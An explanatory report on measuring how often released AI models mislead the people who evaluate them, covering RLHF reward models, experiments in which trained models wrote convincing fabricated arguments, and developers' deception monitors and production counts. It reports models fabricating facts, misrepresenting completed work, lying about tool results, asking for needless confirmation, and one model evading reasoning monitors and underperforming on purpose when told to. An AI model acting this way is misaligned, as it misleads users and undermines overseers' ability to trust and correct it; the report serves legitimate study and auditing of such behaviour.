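# Measuring how often deployed AI models mislead the people who evaluate them: audits and disclosures

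## What counts as misleading an evaluator

Companies that build AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude train them partly on human judgements of their answers. People compare answers, the company turns the comparisons into a score, and training adjusts the model until its answers score well. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. When they can't, a wrong answer that looks right scores as well as a correct one, and training may make the model's errors harder to catch.

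Laboratory experiments have produced this effect. People outside the companies don't know how often it occurs in released products, because the companies hold the conversations, ratings and training records needed to count it. Any count also has to begin with definitions, because people use "misleading" to mean several different things.

Here, an evaluator is the rater, user, expert or automated grader that judges a model's output. A rater is a person paid to judge outputs, whose judgements developers use to train or test a model. An output misleads an evaluator when it is wrong and the evaluator approves it, whether or not the model intended to mislead.

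### How human judgements train a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Their recorded choices are the preference data. The developer then fits a second model, the reward model, to these choices. It assigns each answer a number r, and the gap between two numbers predicts which answer a rater would pick:

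P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Raters are equally likely to prefer either of two answers with equal scores, and they would pick an answer that leads by two points about 88% of the time. In the last step, the main model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the main model to favor high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

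Training on evaluators' preferences does not check whether an answer is true. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), a theoretical study of such comparisons, models an AI system that earns reward when evaluators select its response, even if they want the better-informed one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three scores for an answer: the verdict of a better-informed judge with more time, expertise or tools, here called the reference grade; the verdict of an ordinary rater in a hurry; and the reward model's imitation of that rater, which is the score used in training. If raters tend to overlook some kind of error, the preference data pass that oversight on to the reward model, and optimisation then favours answers that exploit it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists familiar cases: agreement with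 a user who is wrong, long answers that outscore short correct ones, and invalid derivations in which each step seems plausible.

### The rates, with a worked example

Suppose raters have judged 1,000 of a model's outputs from before a round of training and 1,000 from after it, and experts supply reference grades for the same outputs. The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that the raters approve. The misled rate is the share of all outputs that are both wrong and approved, which equals the error rate multiplied by the false approval rate.

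| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 80 |
| Wrong outputs that raters approve | 40 | 48 |
| Error rate | 10% | 8% |
| False approval rate | 40% | 60% |
| Misled rate | 4.0% | 4.8% |

The model's error rate has fallen to 8%, but anyone who relies on the raters' approval is worse off, since 48 wrong answers in a thousand now get through where 40 did before. At this error rate, the misled rate is higher than before whenever the false approval rate exceeds 50%. Approval figures would not reveal the increase either. If raters approve 90% of correct answers in both rounds, total approval rises from 85.0% to 87.6%, so a developer who tracks errors and approval sees both improve. An error rate alone therefore cannot show how often a model misleads the people who judge it.

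Training may have raised the false approval rate from 40% to 60% without favouring persuasive answers. Part of the rise could come from removing the easy errors first. If the 20 errors that disappeared were all among the 60 that raters used to catch, 80 errors remain and raters still approve 40 of them. The false approval rate is then 50%, even though the model words its wrong answers as it did before. Removing easy errors can explain at most 10 of the 20 points. The rest comes from more convincing presentation, from new errors that are harder to spot however they are presented, or from both. Excess false approval is the part of the false approval rate that presentation causes, beyond the difficulty of spotting the error. To isolate it, an experimenter has to hold the error fixed and vary only its presentation.

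### Three claims that need different evidence

A report that a model misled its evaluator may mean only that the evaluator missed an error. Comparing the evaluator's verdict on an output with a reference grade is enough to establish that, but it doesn't show why the evaluator missed the error. The evaluator may have been tired, or the question may have been too hard for anyone with only ten minutes.

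The larger claim, that training made the errors harder to spot, requires comparing the model before and after training, on the same questions, with evaluators who do not know which version they are judging. To attribute the change to human approval, the experimenter also needs a control model whose reward had nothing to do with approval, because other kinds of training can also make answers hard to check. For example, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers, not for raters' approval. At the start of training, contractors with 45 seconds per solution could reliably tell right from wrong. They later became slower and less accurate as the solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways at once and eventually became largely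 unintelligible. However, the published measure is the contractors' overall accuracy, so the result is more about hard-to-read solutions than persuasive errors.

The strongest claim is that the model's reasoning shows it knew its answer was false. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of invented references, distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a stand-in for the real objective while doing worse on the objective itself. Deception in the stricter sense requires the model to represent a difference between what it believes and what it reports, and to act on that difference. A model with no such representation could still have a false approval rate of 60%. Evidence of deception therefore has to come from the model's internal activations or its written reasoning, which is where OpenAI's deception monitors look.

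### The experiment of Wen and colleagues

Most of this discussion goes back to an experiment by Wen and colleagues that addresses the claim about training. They chose two tasks that already had reference grades. For reading comprehension they used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and cut the four answer options down to the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose one and write an argument for it. For programming they used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each, and counted a program as correct only if it passed them all. The models were Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for code, both small even at the time.

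The team used three rewards in training. One reward model for the reading task imitated human ratings of answers and arguments from an earlier study. Another learned general preferences from ChatbotArena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. No suitable ratings existed for programming, so the team watched raters in a pilot, found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in APPS. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, compared with 0.63 between the verdicts of different humans.

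The human part of the study took 150 hours. Thirty-five people recruited on Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each reading question. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run the code and write their own tests. The evaluators judged outputs on 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the model had produced them, and they earned more for correct judgments.

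| Reward in training | Rise in human approval (points) | Human evaluation error, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Human evaluation error is the share of verdicts that disagree with the reference grade, whether they accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups, so better answers explain almost none of the increase in approval. The raters worked at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds versus 540) and writing slightly more tests.

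The false approval figures deserve more weight than the rest because Wen and colleagues computed them only on questions that both versions of the model had answered wrongly. The reading task had two options, so both versions must have defended the same wrong answer, and the 24-point gap must come from the arguments. After training, the arguments contained more convincing fabricated evidence, including invented statistics, and fewer contradictions. The inference is weaker for programming, since two wrong programs can contain different bugs. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. One of them passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but its rater recognized that it was wrong.

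As a control, the team also trained models with true correctness as the reward and repeated the human evaluation on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false approval rate rose far less than under the imitation rewards. In the reading task, the control model's arguments were mostly unconvincing, and raters tended to answer that they were unsure. These results point to the flawed reward as the cause, at least within this setup. They do not contradict Kirchner and colleagues, whose contractors struggled with unreadable solutions.

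The experiment by Wen and colleagues doesn't show whether the RLHF-trained model knew its programs were flawed. They tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Earlier researchers had used one to detect flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, with a score of 99.3% on a scale where 50% is chance. On the RLHF-trained model, the probe did little better than chance. The model may have had no hidden knowledge to find, or the probe may have been measuring the wrong signal.

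### Whether the training resembled commercial practice

Wen and colleagues described their setup as a standard RLHF pipeline, and others accepted this description. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), for example, cites the result as a "performance illusion" inherent in such pipelines. The main challenge comes from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who set out to build on the experiment and found what they regard as major bugs in its code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*).

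Chandna and colleagues object to how little the models could see. During training, the code cut each story off after 482 tokens. They asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough to answer the question, and for about 86 to 88% of examples the answer was no. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, with none of the story. If the model cannot find the right answer and the reward model cannot recognise it, training can reward little besides sounding plausible. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

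They then fixed the setup for the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 to allow longer inputs, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. When they removed the stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

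The original study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that judges in earlier work had also not seen the full story, and his team defended the limits on information as a deliberate choice to imitate human evaluation. This defense has some merit, since a rater with three minutes does not read 5,000 tokens closely. But the published paper does not mention the truncation, and a rater who skims a passage can still judge answers better than a reward model that never receives one. No developer who wanted correct answers would knowingly withhold the text from both the rater and the reward model. The critics' argument is stronger on the reading task, and the size of the original effect there is a poor guide to what ordinary RLHF does.

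However, Chandna and colleagues measured accuracy in their rerun and did not repeat the human study, which leaves the gap shown in the worked example. The repaired model still answered 28% of questions wrongly, and no rater has judged those answers. If raters would have approved 46.7% of the wrong answers before training, as in the original study, the false approval rate could rise to about 85% before the misled rate exceeded its starting value. The rerun is therefore decent evidence that sound training lowers the misled rate on this task, but it provides no evidence about whether the remaining errors became more convincing.

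The programming result has had less scrutiny. The experiment's code cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have pushed the model towards writing dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues suggest this partly explains the result, but they did not retrain the model to test it. They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, though they expect the same faults to affect it.

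They accept that the incentive exists and think it has already led to misleading behaviour in production systems, through training on user feedback. They doubt that the original experiment shows how strongly it operates when the feedback comes from paid annotators. The source matters because a user typically wants an answer and rates it in passing, while an annotator has instructions and, in some projects, a reason to check.

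Training practice has also changed since 2024. The RLHF stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, uses an existing public reward model and collects no new human labels. This stage is used to improve open-ended responses, whose correctness can't be checked automatically. If commercial pipelines are similar, reward models trained on human preferences now have less influence on tasks like those in APPS, where tests can check the answers, and more on advice, summaries and explanations. Reference grades are hardest to obtain for those outputs.

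### Later experiments, and the missing rate

Work since then has mostly replaced the human evaluator with an automated one. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained to write clinical notes, which an automated judge scored for completeness. The share of notes with three or more fabricated vital signs rose from 0.81% to 22.12%. After an editing model added penalties for fabrication to the judge's rubric, the same training brought the share down to 0.19%. This is a cleaner demonstration that training against a fixed judge increases errors the judge misses, and that a better judge can reduce them. However, the reference scores came from another AI model, and no clinician approved or rejected the notes.

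Other striking numbers measure something different. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found much more false information and misrepresentation after training that rewarded only a shift in the listener's belief. But persuasion was the stated goal of that training, whereas the worry about RLHF is that persuasion appears without being a goal. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), evaluators who had or were working towards biomedical doctorates mistook 55% of a trained model's research abstracts for reference texts, compared with 44% before training. An abstract can pass for a reference text without containing an error, so the figure is not a false approval rate.

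None of these results can be converted into a rate for a product on sale today. In the original study, for example, Wen and colleagues drew 200 of their 250 questions per task from those on which both versions were right or both were wrong, and balanced the two groups. They later reweighted the approval and error figures, but the questions still came from two demanding test sets. Multiplying the error rates under the general reward model by the false approval rates gives a misled rate of roughly 22% before training and 35% after it. Those rates are for a 7-billion-parameter model guessing between two options about stories it had mostly not received. Estimating the rate for a current assistant would require a random sample of production outputs (answers and actions that a released model gave to real users), with the recipient's verdict and a reference grade for each.

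## What developers' own monitoring of real traffic has found

Developers already have the random samples of conversations needed to estimate how often models mislead people, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published counts from theirs. Automated graders produced these counts by checking conversations for signs of misbehaviour. The counts are the best public evidence on how often released models deceive people, but nobody can calculate from them how often people are misled.

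### The deception monitor behind GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the safety document published with the model, reports how often two OpenAI models deceived users in ordinary use. OpenAI defines deception as an answer that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. The company attributes part of the problem to training, in which a model may learn to trick fallible graders.

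OpenAI ran a monitor over the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, in a large set of conversations representative of production traffic. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3, the company's previous reasoning model, and about 2.1% of responses from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5.

A second classification step sorted the flags by type. gpt-5-thinking did better than o3 in every category except one, in which the model decided not to cite sources even though its standing instructions required them. In many of those cases no relevant source existed, so it is hard to say anyone was deceived. OpenAI acknowledges that the totals mix fairly minor types of deception with more concerning ones.

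Tests designed to provoke deception gave far higher rates. When OpenAI disabled the browsing tool that a task required, o3 answered deceptively 61% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 11%. When OpenAI removed the image that a question was about, the rates were 87% and 9%. The rate in real traffic therefore depends heavily on how often users put the model in such situations, and it can change as users' habits change.

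### Why precision and recall do not fix the true rate

OpenAI checked the monitor on an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations. It estimated a precision of 81% (the share of flags that were correct) and a recall of 84% (the share of deceptive cases that the monitor flagged). Precision rarely carries over from one dataset to another, so these estimates can't reliably correct o3's 4.8% for the monitor's errors. Multiplying 4.8% by 0.81 and dividing by 0.84 would give a true rate of 4.6% only if 81% of the flags were also correct in production.

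Some flags are correct and others fall on honest responses:

flagged rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Here the false-positive rate is the share of honest responses that the monitor flags. Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

OpenAI published the flagged rates and the recall but no false-positive rate. The table below shows illustrative calculations using 84% recall and three assumed false-positive rates.

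| Assumed false-positive rate | True rate, o3 | True rate, gpt-5-thinking | Correct share of flags, o3 | Correct share of flags, gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 80% | 53% |
| 2% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 60% | 5% |

With a false-positive rate of 1%, the same monitor would have a precision of 80% on o3 and 53% on gpt-5-thinking. The monitor would work equally well on both models, but gpt-5-thinking deceives less often, so honest responses would make up a larger share of those flagged.

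For the same reason, the published precision of 81% depends on how common deception was in the validation set, and OpenAI does not give that share. If half of the conversations were deceptive, a precision of 81% and a recall of 84% would mean that the monitor flagged nearly 20% of the honest ones. Its false-positive rate in production must have been much lower, because it flagged only 2.1% of everything gpt-5-thinking wrote. The implied rate falls to about 2.2% if 10% of the validation conversations were deceptive, and to about 1.0% if 5% were. Honest conversations in a validation set may also be harder to judge than ordinary ones, in which case the production rate could not be calculated even if the share of deceptive conversations were known.

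The monitor's false-positive rate on gpt-5-thinking cannot exceed 2.1%, the total rate at which it flagged that model. If the false-positive rate and recall are the same for both models, o3's true rate of deception is between 3.3% and 5.7%, and gpt-5-thinking's is between zero and 2.5%. Under those assumptions, o3 was clearly more deceptive, but gpt-5-thinking's rate could be anywhere from almost zero to a little under half of o3's.

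The recall figure is also uncertain because it covers only deception that someone had already identified and put into the dataset. If production traffic contains other kinds, real recall is lower and the true rates are higher than any in the table. Checking a few hundred production flags by hand would be enough to estimate the monitor's precision. Measuring recall would take much more work, because someone would have to search the unflagged responses for rare cases.

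### The counts for GPT-5.4

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, gives more detailed numbers. The researchers were testing whether they could forecast a model's misbehaviour before its release, so they had to count how often it misbehaved afterwards. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, they analysed about 700,000 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026. GPT-5 Thinking graded only the last answer in each conversation, using a separate prompt for each of 20 categories. For the categories in the table below, the grader also received GPT-5.4 Thinking's full reasoning.

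| Category | What the grader looks for | Flags per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Presents something as true although the reasoning indicates that it is not | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | Claims to have finished a task or answered a question without doing so | 259.1 |
| Conceals uncertainty | Presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 246.8 |
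| Lying about tools | Misstates what a tool returned, or invents a result | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | Uses the browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched | 35.2 |
| Claims real-world experiences | Claims first-hand experiences, possessions or contacts | 34.5 |
| Confirmation hacking | Asks for needless confirmation instead of doing the task | 17.6 |
| Claims background work | Tells the user it is working in the background when it is not | 8.3 |
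| Evaluation awareness | States in its reasoning that it is in a test | 2.2 |

The other eleven categories cover content that OpenAI's policies forbid. Per 100,000 turns, the graders flagged sexual content 110.2 times, harassment 63.4, hate 39.0, encouragement of emotional reliance 32.1, help with violent wrongdoing 15.9, graphic violence 13.7, sexual content involving minors 12.3, help with non-violent wrongdoing 11.4, reinforcement of delusional or manic beliefs 5.2, extremism 4.6 and unsafe help with self-harm 3.7. Most of these violations don't mislead anyone, since a user who asks for a forbidden story, for example, knows what they are getting.

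Fabricated facts turned up in roughly one turn in 310. The sample is large enough that chance has little effect on the four biggest figures, but grading error could distort them. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards. They caution that the graders may be imperfect but give no precision or recall for individual categories. A grader that flagged few turns can have raised only a few false alarms. The grader for background work, for instance, flagged 8.3 turns in 100,000, so its false alarms cannot exceed that rate, but all of those flags could be wrong.

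These figures can't support a comparison with the 2.1% for gpt-5-thinking, because the two measurements differ in too many ways. The 2025 figure came from a monitor for deception in general. The 2026 figures came from separate graders, each with its own definition, and Williams and colleagues had refined those definitions in the meantime. The first eight rows total 1.13% of turns if no turn fell into two categories, and 0.32% if the categories overlapped as much as possible. Both totals are lower than 2.1%, but a change of grader alone could move a rate by more than the difference between the 2025 and 2026 totals.

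The traffic may also differ. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to train on their data. They excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, traffic through the API (the interface that other companies build on) and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For technical reasons, they also excluded every conversation with an attached file. OpenAI did not publish a comparable list of exclusions for the 2025 sample.

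These exclusions probably matter for deception in particular. A false claim to have finished the work does the most damage when an agent has been working alone for an hour, as happens in Codex. Missing or unreadable files are also a known trigger for deception, as o3's 87% rate on questions with the image removed suggests. The GPT-5.4 rates therefore describe ordinary chat, and rates for coding and office work could be considerably higher.

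### Monitors that depend on readable reasoning

The grader can flag a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning contains some sign that the claim is untrue. OpenAI made this point about its 2025 figures, saying that models that do not reason in writing may deceive users just as often, but that their deception is much harder to study without a chain of thought.

Access to a model's reasoning helps a monitor detect some kinds of misbehaviour more than others. In OpenAI's own test suites, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Williams and colleagues found a smaller difference when they estimated misbehaviour rates from old public conversations. Their estimates for the misalignment categories differed from the production rates by an average factor of 2.5 with the reasoning and 3.1 without it, a difference that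 was not statistically significant. Some kinds of misbehaviour are clear from the answer alone. For example, a chatbot's promise to deliver a file in three hours is false regardless of the model's reasoning. But a reader who sees only the answer cannot tell whether a fabricated fact is a lie or an honest mistake.

Until recently OpenAI could argue that its models were bad at disguising their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) reported tests in which the model had to follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. It succeeded 0.3% of the time when the reasoning was 10,000 characters long. Even then, the monitoring had weaknesses. In one set of tests on scheming, the monitor often flagged behaviour that a separate grader did not count as the failure in question, and it missed cases that the grader did count. OpenAI attributed most of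 this to a mismatch between the two graders and withdrew the tests until it could fix the problem.

By September, six months later, OpenAI's position had changed. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is significantly better at controlling its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to write down anything incriminating. Telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could make it write disproportionately little, which occasionally let it evade monitors that saw only that reasoning. When OpenAI instructed it to underperform deliberately without getting caught, it succeeded. It can also complete many more tasks without written reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text. Most of the evidence for evasion comes from tests that asked for it, but the standard tests, which do not, also showed a decline.

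OpenAI had two models, Sol and Astra, continue 54,218 past coding tasks from its own employees in a simulated environment, and a monitor used their chains of thought to flag misbehaviour. It flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol (0.135% of tasks) and 34 times for Astra (0.063%). Milder flags, which include overstated confidence and exaggerated success, fell from 19.46% of tasks for Sol to 13.62% for Astra. Both drops could mean that Astra behaved better, or that its chain of thought revealed less of its misbehaviour. For the second explanation alone to account for the drop in serious flags, the monitor's recall would have to be a little more than half lower for Astra than for Sol, for example 39% instead of 84%.

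A fall that large seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because Astra also did better on a test that needs no access to its reasoning. OpenAI gave both models tasks that required a search tool, made the tool unavailable and checked whether the final message disclosed this. Sol's messages omitted it ten times as often as Astra's. The improvement is probably real, but its size in those coding tasks is uncertain. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's external tool-using traffic, so it should be able to count the flags from real use. To interpret that count, it would need a new estimate of the monitor's recall on Astra.

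### What a flag leaves out

A monitor of this kind detects broken rules and mismatches between a model's reasoning and its answer. Either can occur without the evaluator approving a wrong answer, so even a perfect monitor would not measure how often evaluators are misled.

A monitor's deception rate could be higher or lower than the rate at which users are misled, and no fixed factor converts one into the other. If a model confidently gives a wrong drug dosage that matches its reasoning, the monitor has nothing to flag, but a user who believes the answer has been misled. The programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues might not have triggered a deception monitor either, since their probe found no clear sign that the model knew of the flaws. Conversely, if a model claims to be compiling a report in the background, the monitor flags the claim even when the user sees through it. Calculator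 hacking is harder to classify, since the sum may well be right.

For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI used an automated grader to look for factual errors in answers to prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic. The grader agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims. On these prompts, gpt-5-thinking gave 78% fewer responses with a major error than o3 did. In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) was less common with gpt-5-main, the faster version of GPT-5, than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI also uses data on which responses people prefer to train the software that picks a GPT-5 model for each request. The card does not combine error and preference data to show what share of wrong responses users approved.

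### Searching by the user's reaction

In another OpenAI project, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), reasoning models searched past ChatGPT conversations for points where the user's mood got worse. The same models then considered whether something ChatGPT had done might explain the change, quoted the evidence and grouped similar cases. The project aimed to find failures that nobody had thought to test for. It used mood only to direct the search, not as a training target.

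Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one of them, a user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT named a different, weaker earthquake from out-of-date sources and stood by its answer each time the user questioned it. Another user waited hours for work that ChatGPT had said it would do in the background, until it said that it could not. A third asked for an Excel macro in ambiguous terms, ran the code and lost whole rows of data.

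The macro is the most relevant case because the user accepted the code and the mistake showed only when it ran. If the user had not come back to complain, the conversation would have looked like a success. Later messages can therefore show that an evaluator was misled earlier, at least when the error has quick and visible consequences. Bad advice about a pension or a rash does not usually lead to a complaint the same day.

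The method is poorly suited to finding other failures, because someone who believes a wrong answer is generally satisfied with it. Sheahan reports that the models also found some failures that users seemed not to notice, but the search still began with conversations that had gone badly. If one conversation in ten goes badly (an assumed figure), a doubled risk means that those conversations contain only about a fifth of all violations. The post gives neither the share of conversations that go badly nor a violation rate for either group, so its examples and ratio don't establish how often violations occur.

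The audit also needed capable judging models. Sheahan tested three generations of them on a set of conversations with extra problem cases added. The newer models found more of the real problems, raised fewer false alarms, and gave severity scores closer to those of human experts. In her view, even o1, a leading model about a year earlier, was not capable enough for this kind of audit.

### Setting user ratings beside labels

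Anthropic has come closest to publishing the missing combination. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for disempowerment, which they define as a person ending up with false beliefs, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions that go against their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so they mostly measured the potential for these outcomes.

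A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. The category closest to misleading an evaluator is reality distortion, which counts as severe when Claude confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information. The classifier found severe potential for it in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. It found signs that the user had accepted a distortion, such as acting on it, in 0.048% of conversations. Most of these users kept believing the distortion, so a search for disappointed users would probably have missed them.

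The rates varied widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% on health and wellness, and under 1% on software. Claude most often endorsed what the user already believed, such as a story of persecution or a theory about what another person was secretly thinking, and rarely invented things outright. Experts could not easily grade many of these answers as right or wrong, because neither Claude nor the user knows what the absent person thinks.

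Sharma and colleagues checked the classifier against human labels, and more than 95% of its ratings fell within one step of the human one. This is a lenient standard, because on a four-step scale a classifier that always answered "mild" would miss by more than one step only on the severe cases. The initial screening also missed a little over 10% of the conversations rated moderate or severe on any of the measures. The 0.076% figure is therefore open to the same doubt as OpenAI's figures, and more so because the behaviour is rarer. False alarms on one conversation in 2,000 would account for most of it.

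The ratings analysis used a separate set of conversations, in which users had chosen to give feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. These users, who were in effect evaluating a released product, gave a thumbs-up more often than the baseline when the classifier found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This held for all three kinds. The result fits the previous section's account of training, because ratings like these can become preference data. In a test on artificial prompts, a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more disempowering response.

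Still, a high rate of thumbs-up is not a false approval rate. The classifier flagged conversations in which Claude wrote someone's break-up message or passed moral judgement on a partner, and such answers need not contain any error. Few people rate their conversations, and those who do may differ from everyone else. The topic could also affect ratings, since someone discussing a relationship may rate more generously than someone whose code still doesn't run. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that some people may want to defer to an AI.

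Claude models labelled the conversations with Claude, and GPT-5 Thinking graded GPT-5.4. A grader from the same family as the model it grades may mistake the same wrong answers for correct ones, and these counts miss any error that both the user and the grader accept.

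## How independent experts would re-grade a sample of outputs

When the user and the automated grader both accept an error, only a better-informed reviewer will find it. Expert re-grading checks a random sample of outputs for such errors. An ordinary evaluator judges each output, then a specialist who doesn't know that verdict judges it with more time and better tools. The auditor counts the outputs that the evaluator approved and the specialist found wrong. The statistics are well understood, but it is harder to decide who should control each step, because the developer holds the logs and has a stake in the result.

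### Choosing the traffic and drawing the sample

The auditor first records which products, model versions, languages and weeks the rate will cover. A developer could leave out its coding agent or every conversation with an attachment to get a lower rate, or it may do so for honest technical reasons, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4. The auditor should therefore publish the share of all outputs that the audit covers next to the rate.

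A sample from a single week could easily misstate a model's usual rate of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly misbehaviour rates for several GPT-5 models and found that the median variation within one model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may explain some of the variation within a deployment. The auditor also has to choose whether to sample turns or users. Williams and colleagues sampled turns uniformly, which gives heavy users more weight. Sampling users first and then one turn from each would instead estimate how often the average user gets a misleading answer.

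Someone other than the developer should draw the sample. For example, the developer could fix the list of eligible outputs and publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the list. The auditor would then pick the random numbers that select the outputs, so the developer can't influence which ones are chosen. This doesn't protect against a list that was incomplete from the start, so the auditor would also need to compare its length with something harder for the developer to alter, such as billing records.

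Some of the selected outputs will be missing, because users have deleted them or because removing personal details left nothing to judge. If the auditor drops these without reporting it, the developer's privacy filter partly determines the result. If 5% are missing and the misled rate among the rest is 2%, the rate for the full sample is between 1.9%, if none of the missing outputs misled anyone, and 6.9%, if all of them did.

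### Two verdicts on the same output

The evaluator should judge the output under conditions like those in which people use or rate the model. Sometimes the logs already contain a verdict, such as a thumbs-up, an accepted code edit or a paid rater's score. Few users leave ratings, though, so for most outputs the auditor would have to recruit people, show them the conversation and give them about as much time as a real user or rater spends. Recruits don't know the user's circumstances and have no stake in the answer, so their verdicts only approximate the user's.

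The experiment by Wen and colleagues is the closest precedent for this step. It limited evaluators' time, hid which model wrote each output, and never showed an evaluator the same question twice, since a second encounter might make errors easier to catch. Evaluators stated their confidence on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. The pay discouraged them from staying undecided. A programming evaluator who chose 75% earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong, while an undecided one earned $2 either way. Real users have no such incentive and may stay undecided. An auditor has to settle details like these in advance because each can change the false approval rate. A developer that wrote the instructions could lower the rate by allowing more time or by hinting that many answers contain errors.

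Specialists in the subject set the reference grades, with no tight time limit and with access to sources, software and test suites. They shouldn't know the evaluator's verdict or the name of the model. Since regular graders may learn to recognise a model's style, the auditor can mix in answers from other models and from people. Wen and colleagues describe the ideal as combining the verdicts of several untimed experts. The reading questions in their experiment came with answers that three to five untimed readers had settled.

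Experts can also be misled. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check outputs may be fooled like anyone else. Reading an answer more slowly does little to prevent this, so experts should look up the citations, redo the calculations and run the code. The developer could also bias the re-grading through its choice of experts, or by supplying grading rules that count only major errors.

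### Settling disagreements and fixing the calculation

A second expert should independently grade a random share of the outputs, and a third should settle disagreements without knowing who gave which verdict. The developer should be able to contest verdicts, because it will sometimes be right. For example, an answer that looks wrong may have followed an instruction that the expert overlooked. But the developer has no reason to contest verdicts in its favour, so if adjudicators review only the verdicts it contests, every correction lowers the measured rate of misleading outputs. To reduce this bias, the auditor can send the same adjudicators a matching set of outputs that the first expert passed, without telling them which outputs the developer has contested.

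Once the grades are final, the auditor calculates the misled rate and the false approval rate. The cut-offs and the calculation should be public before anyone sees the grades. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, revised them on 20 April after improving their method, and did not look at the outcomes until 21 April. They later found that one registered figure, 74 cases of fabricated facts per 100,000 turns for the previous model, should have been 267.7. The mistake had favoured their method. They corrected it openly, and anyone can see what changed by checking the public registration.

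### How many outputs the experts must grade

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the classical 95% interval for an average as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × √(variance / n), where n is the sample size. For a yes-or-no outcome that occurs at rate p, the variance is p(1 − p). Setting the half-width of the interval to d and solving for n gives the sample size:

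n = z²p(1 − p) / d²

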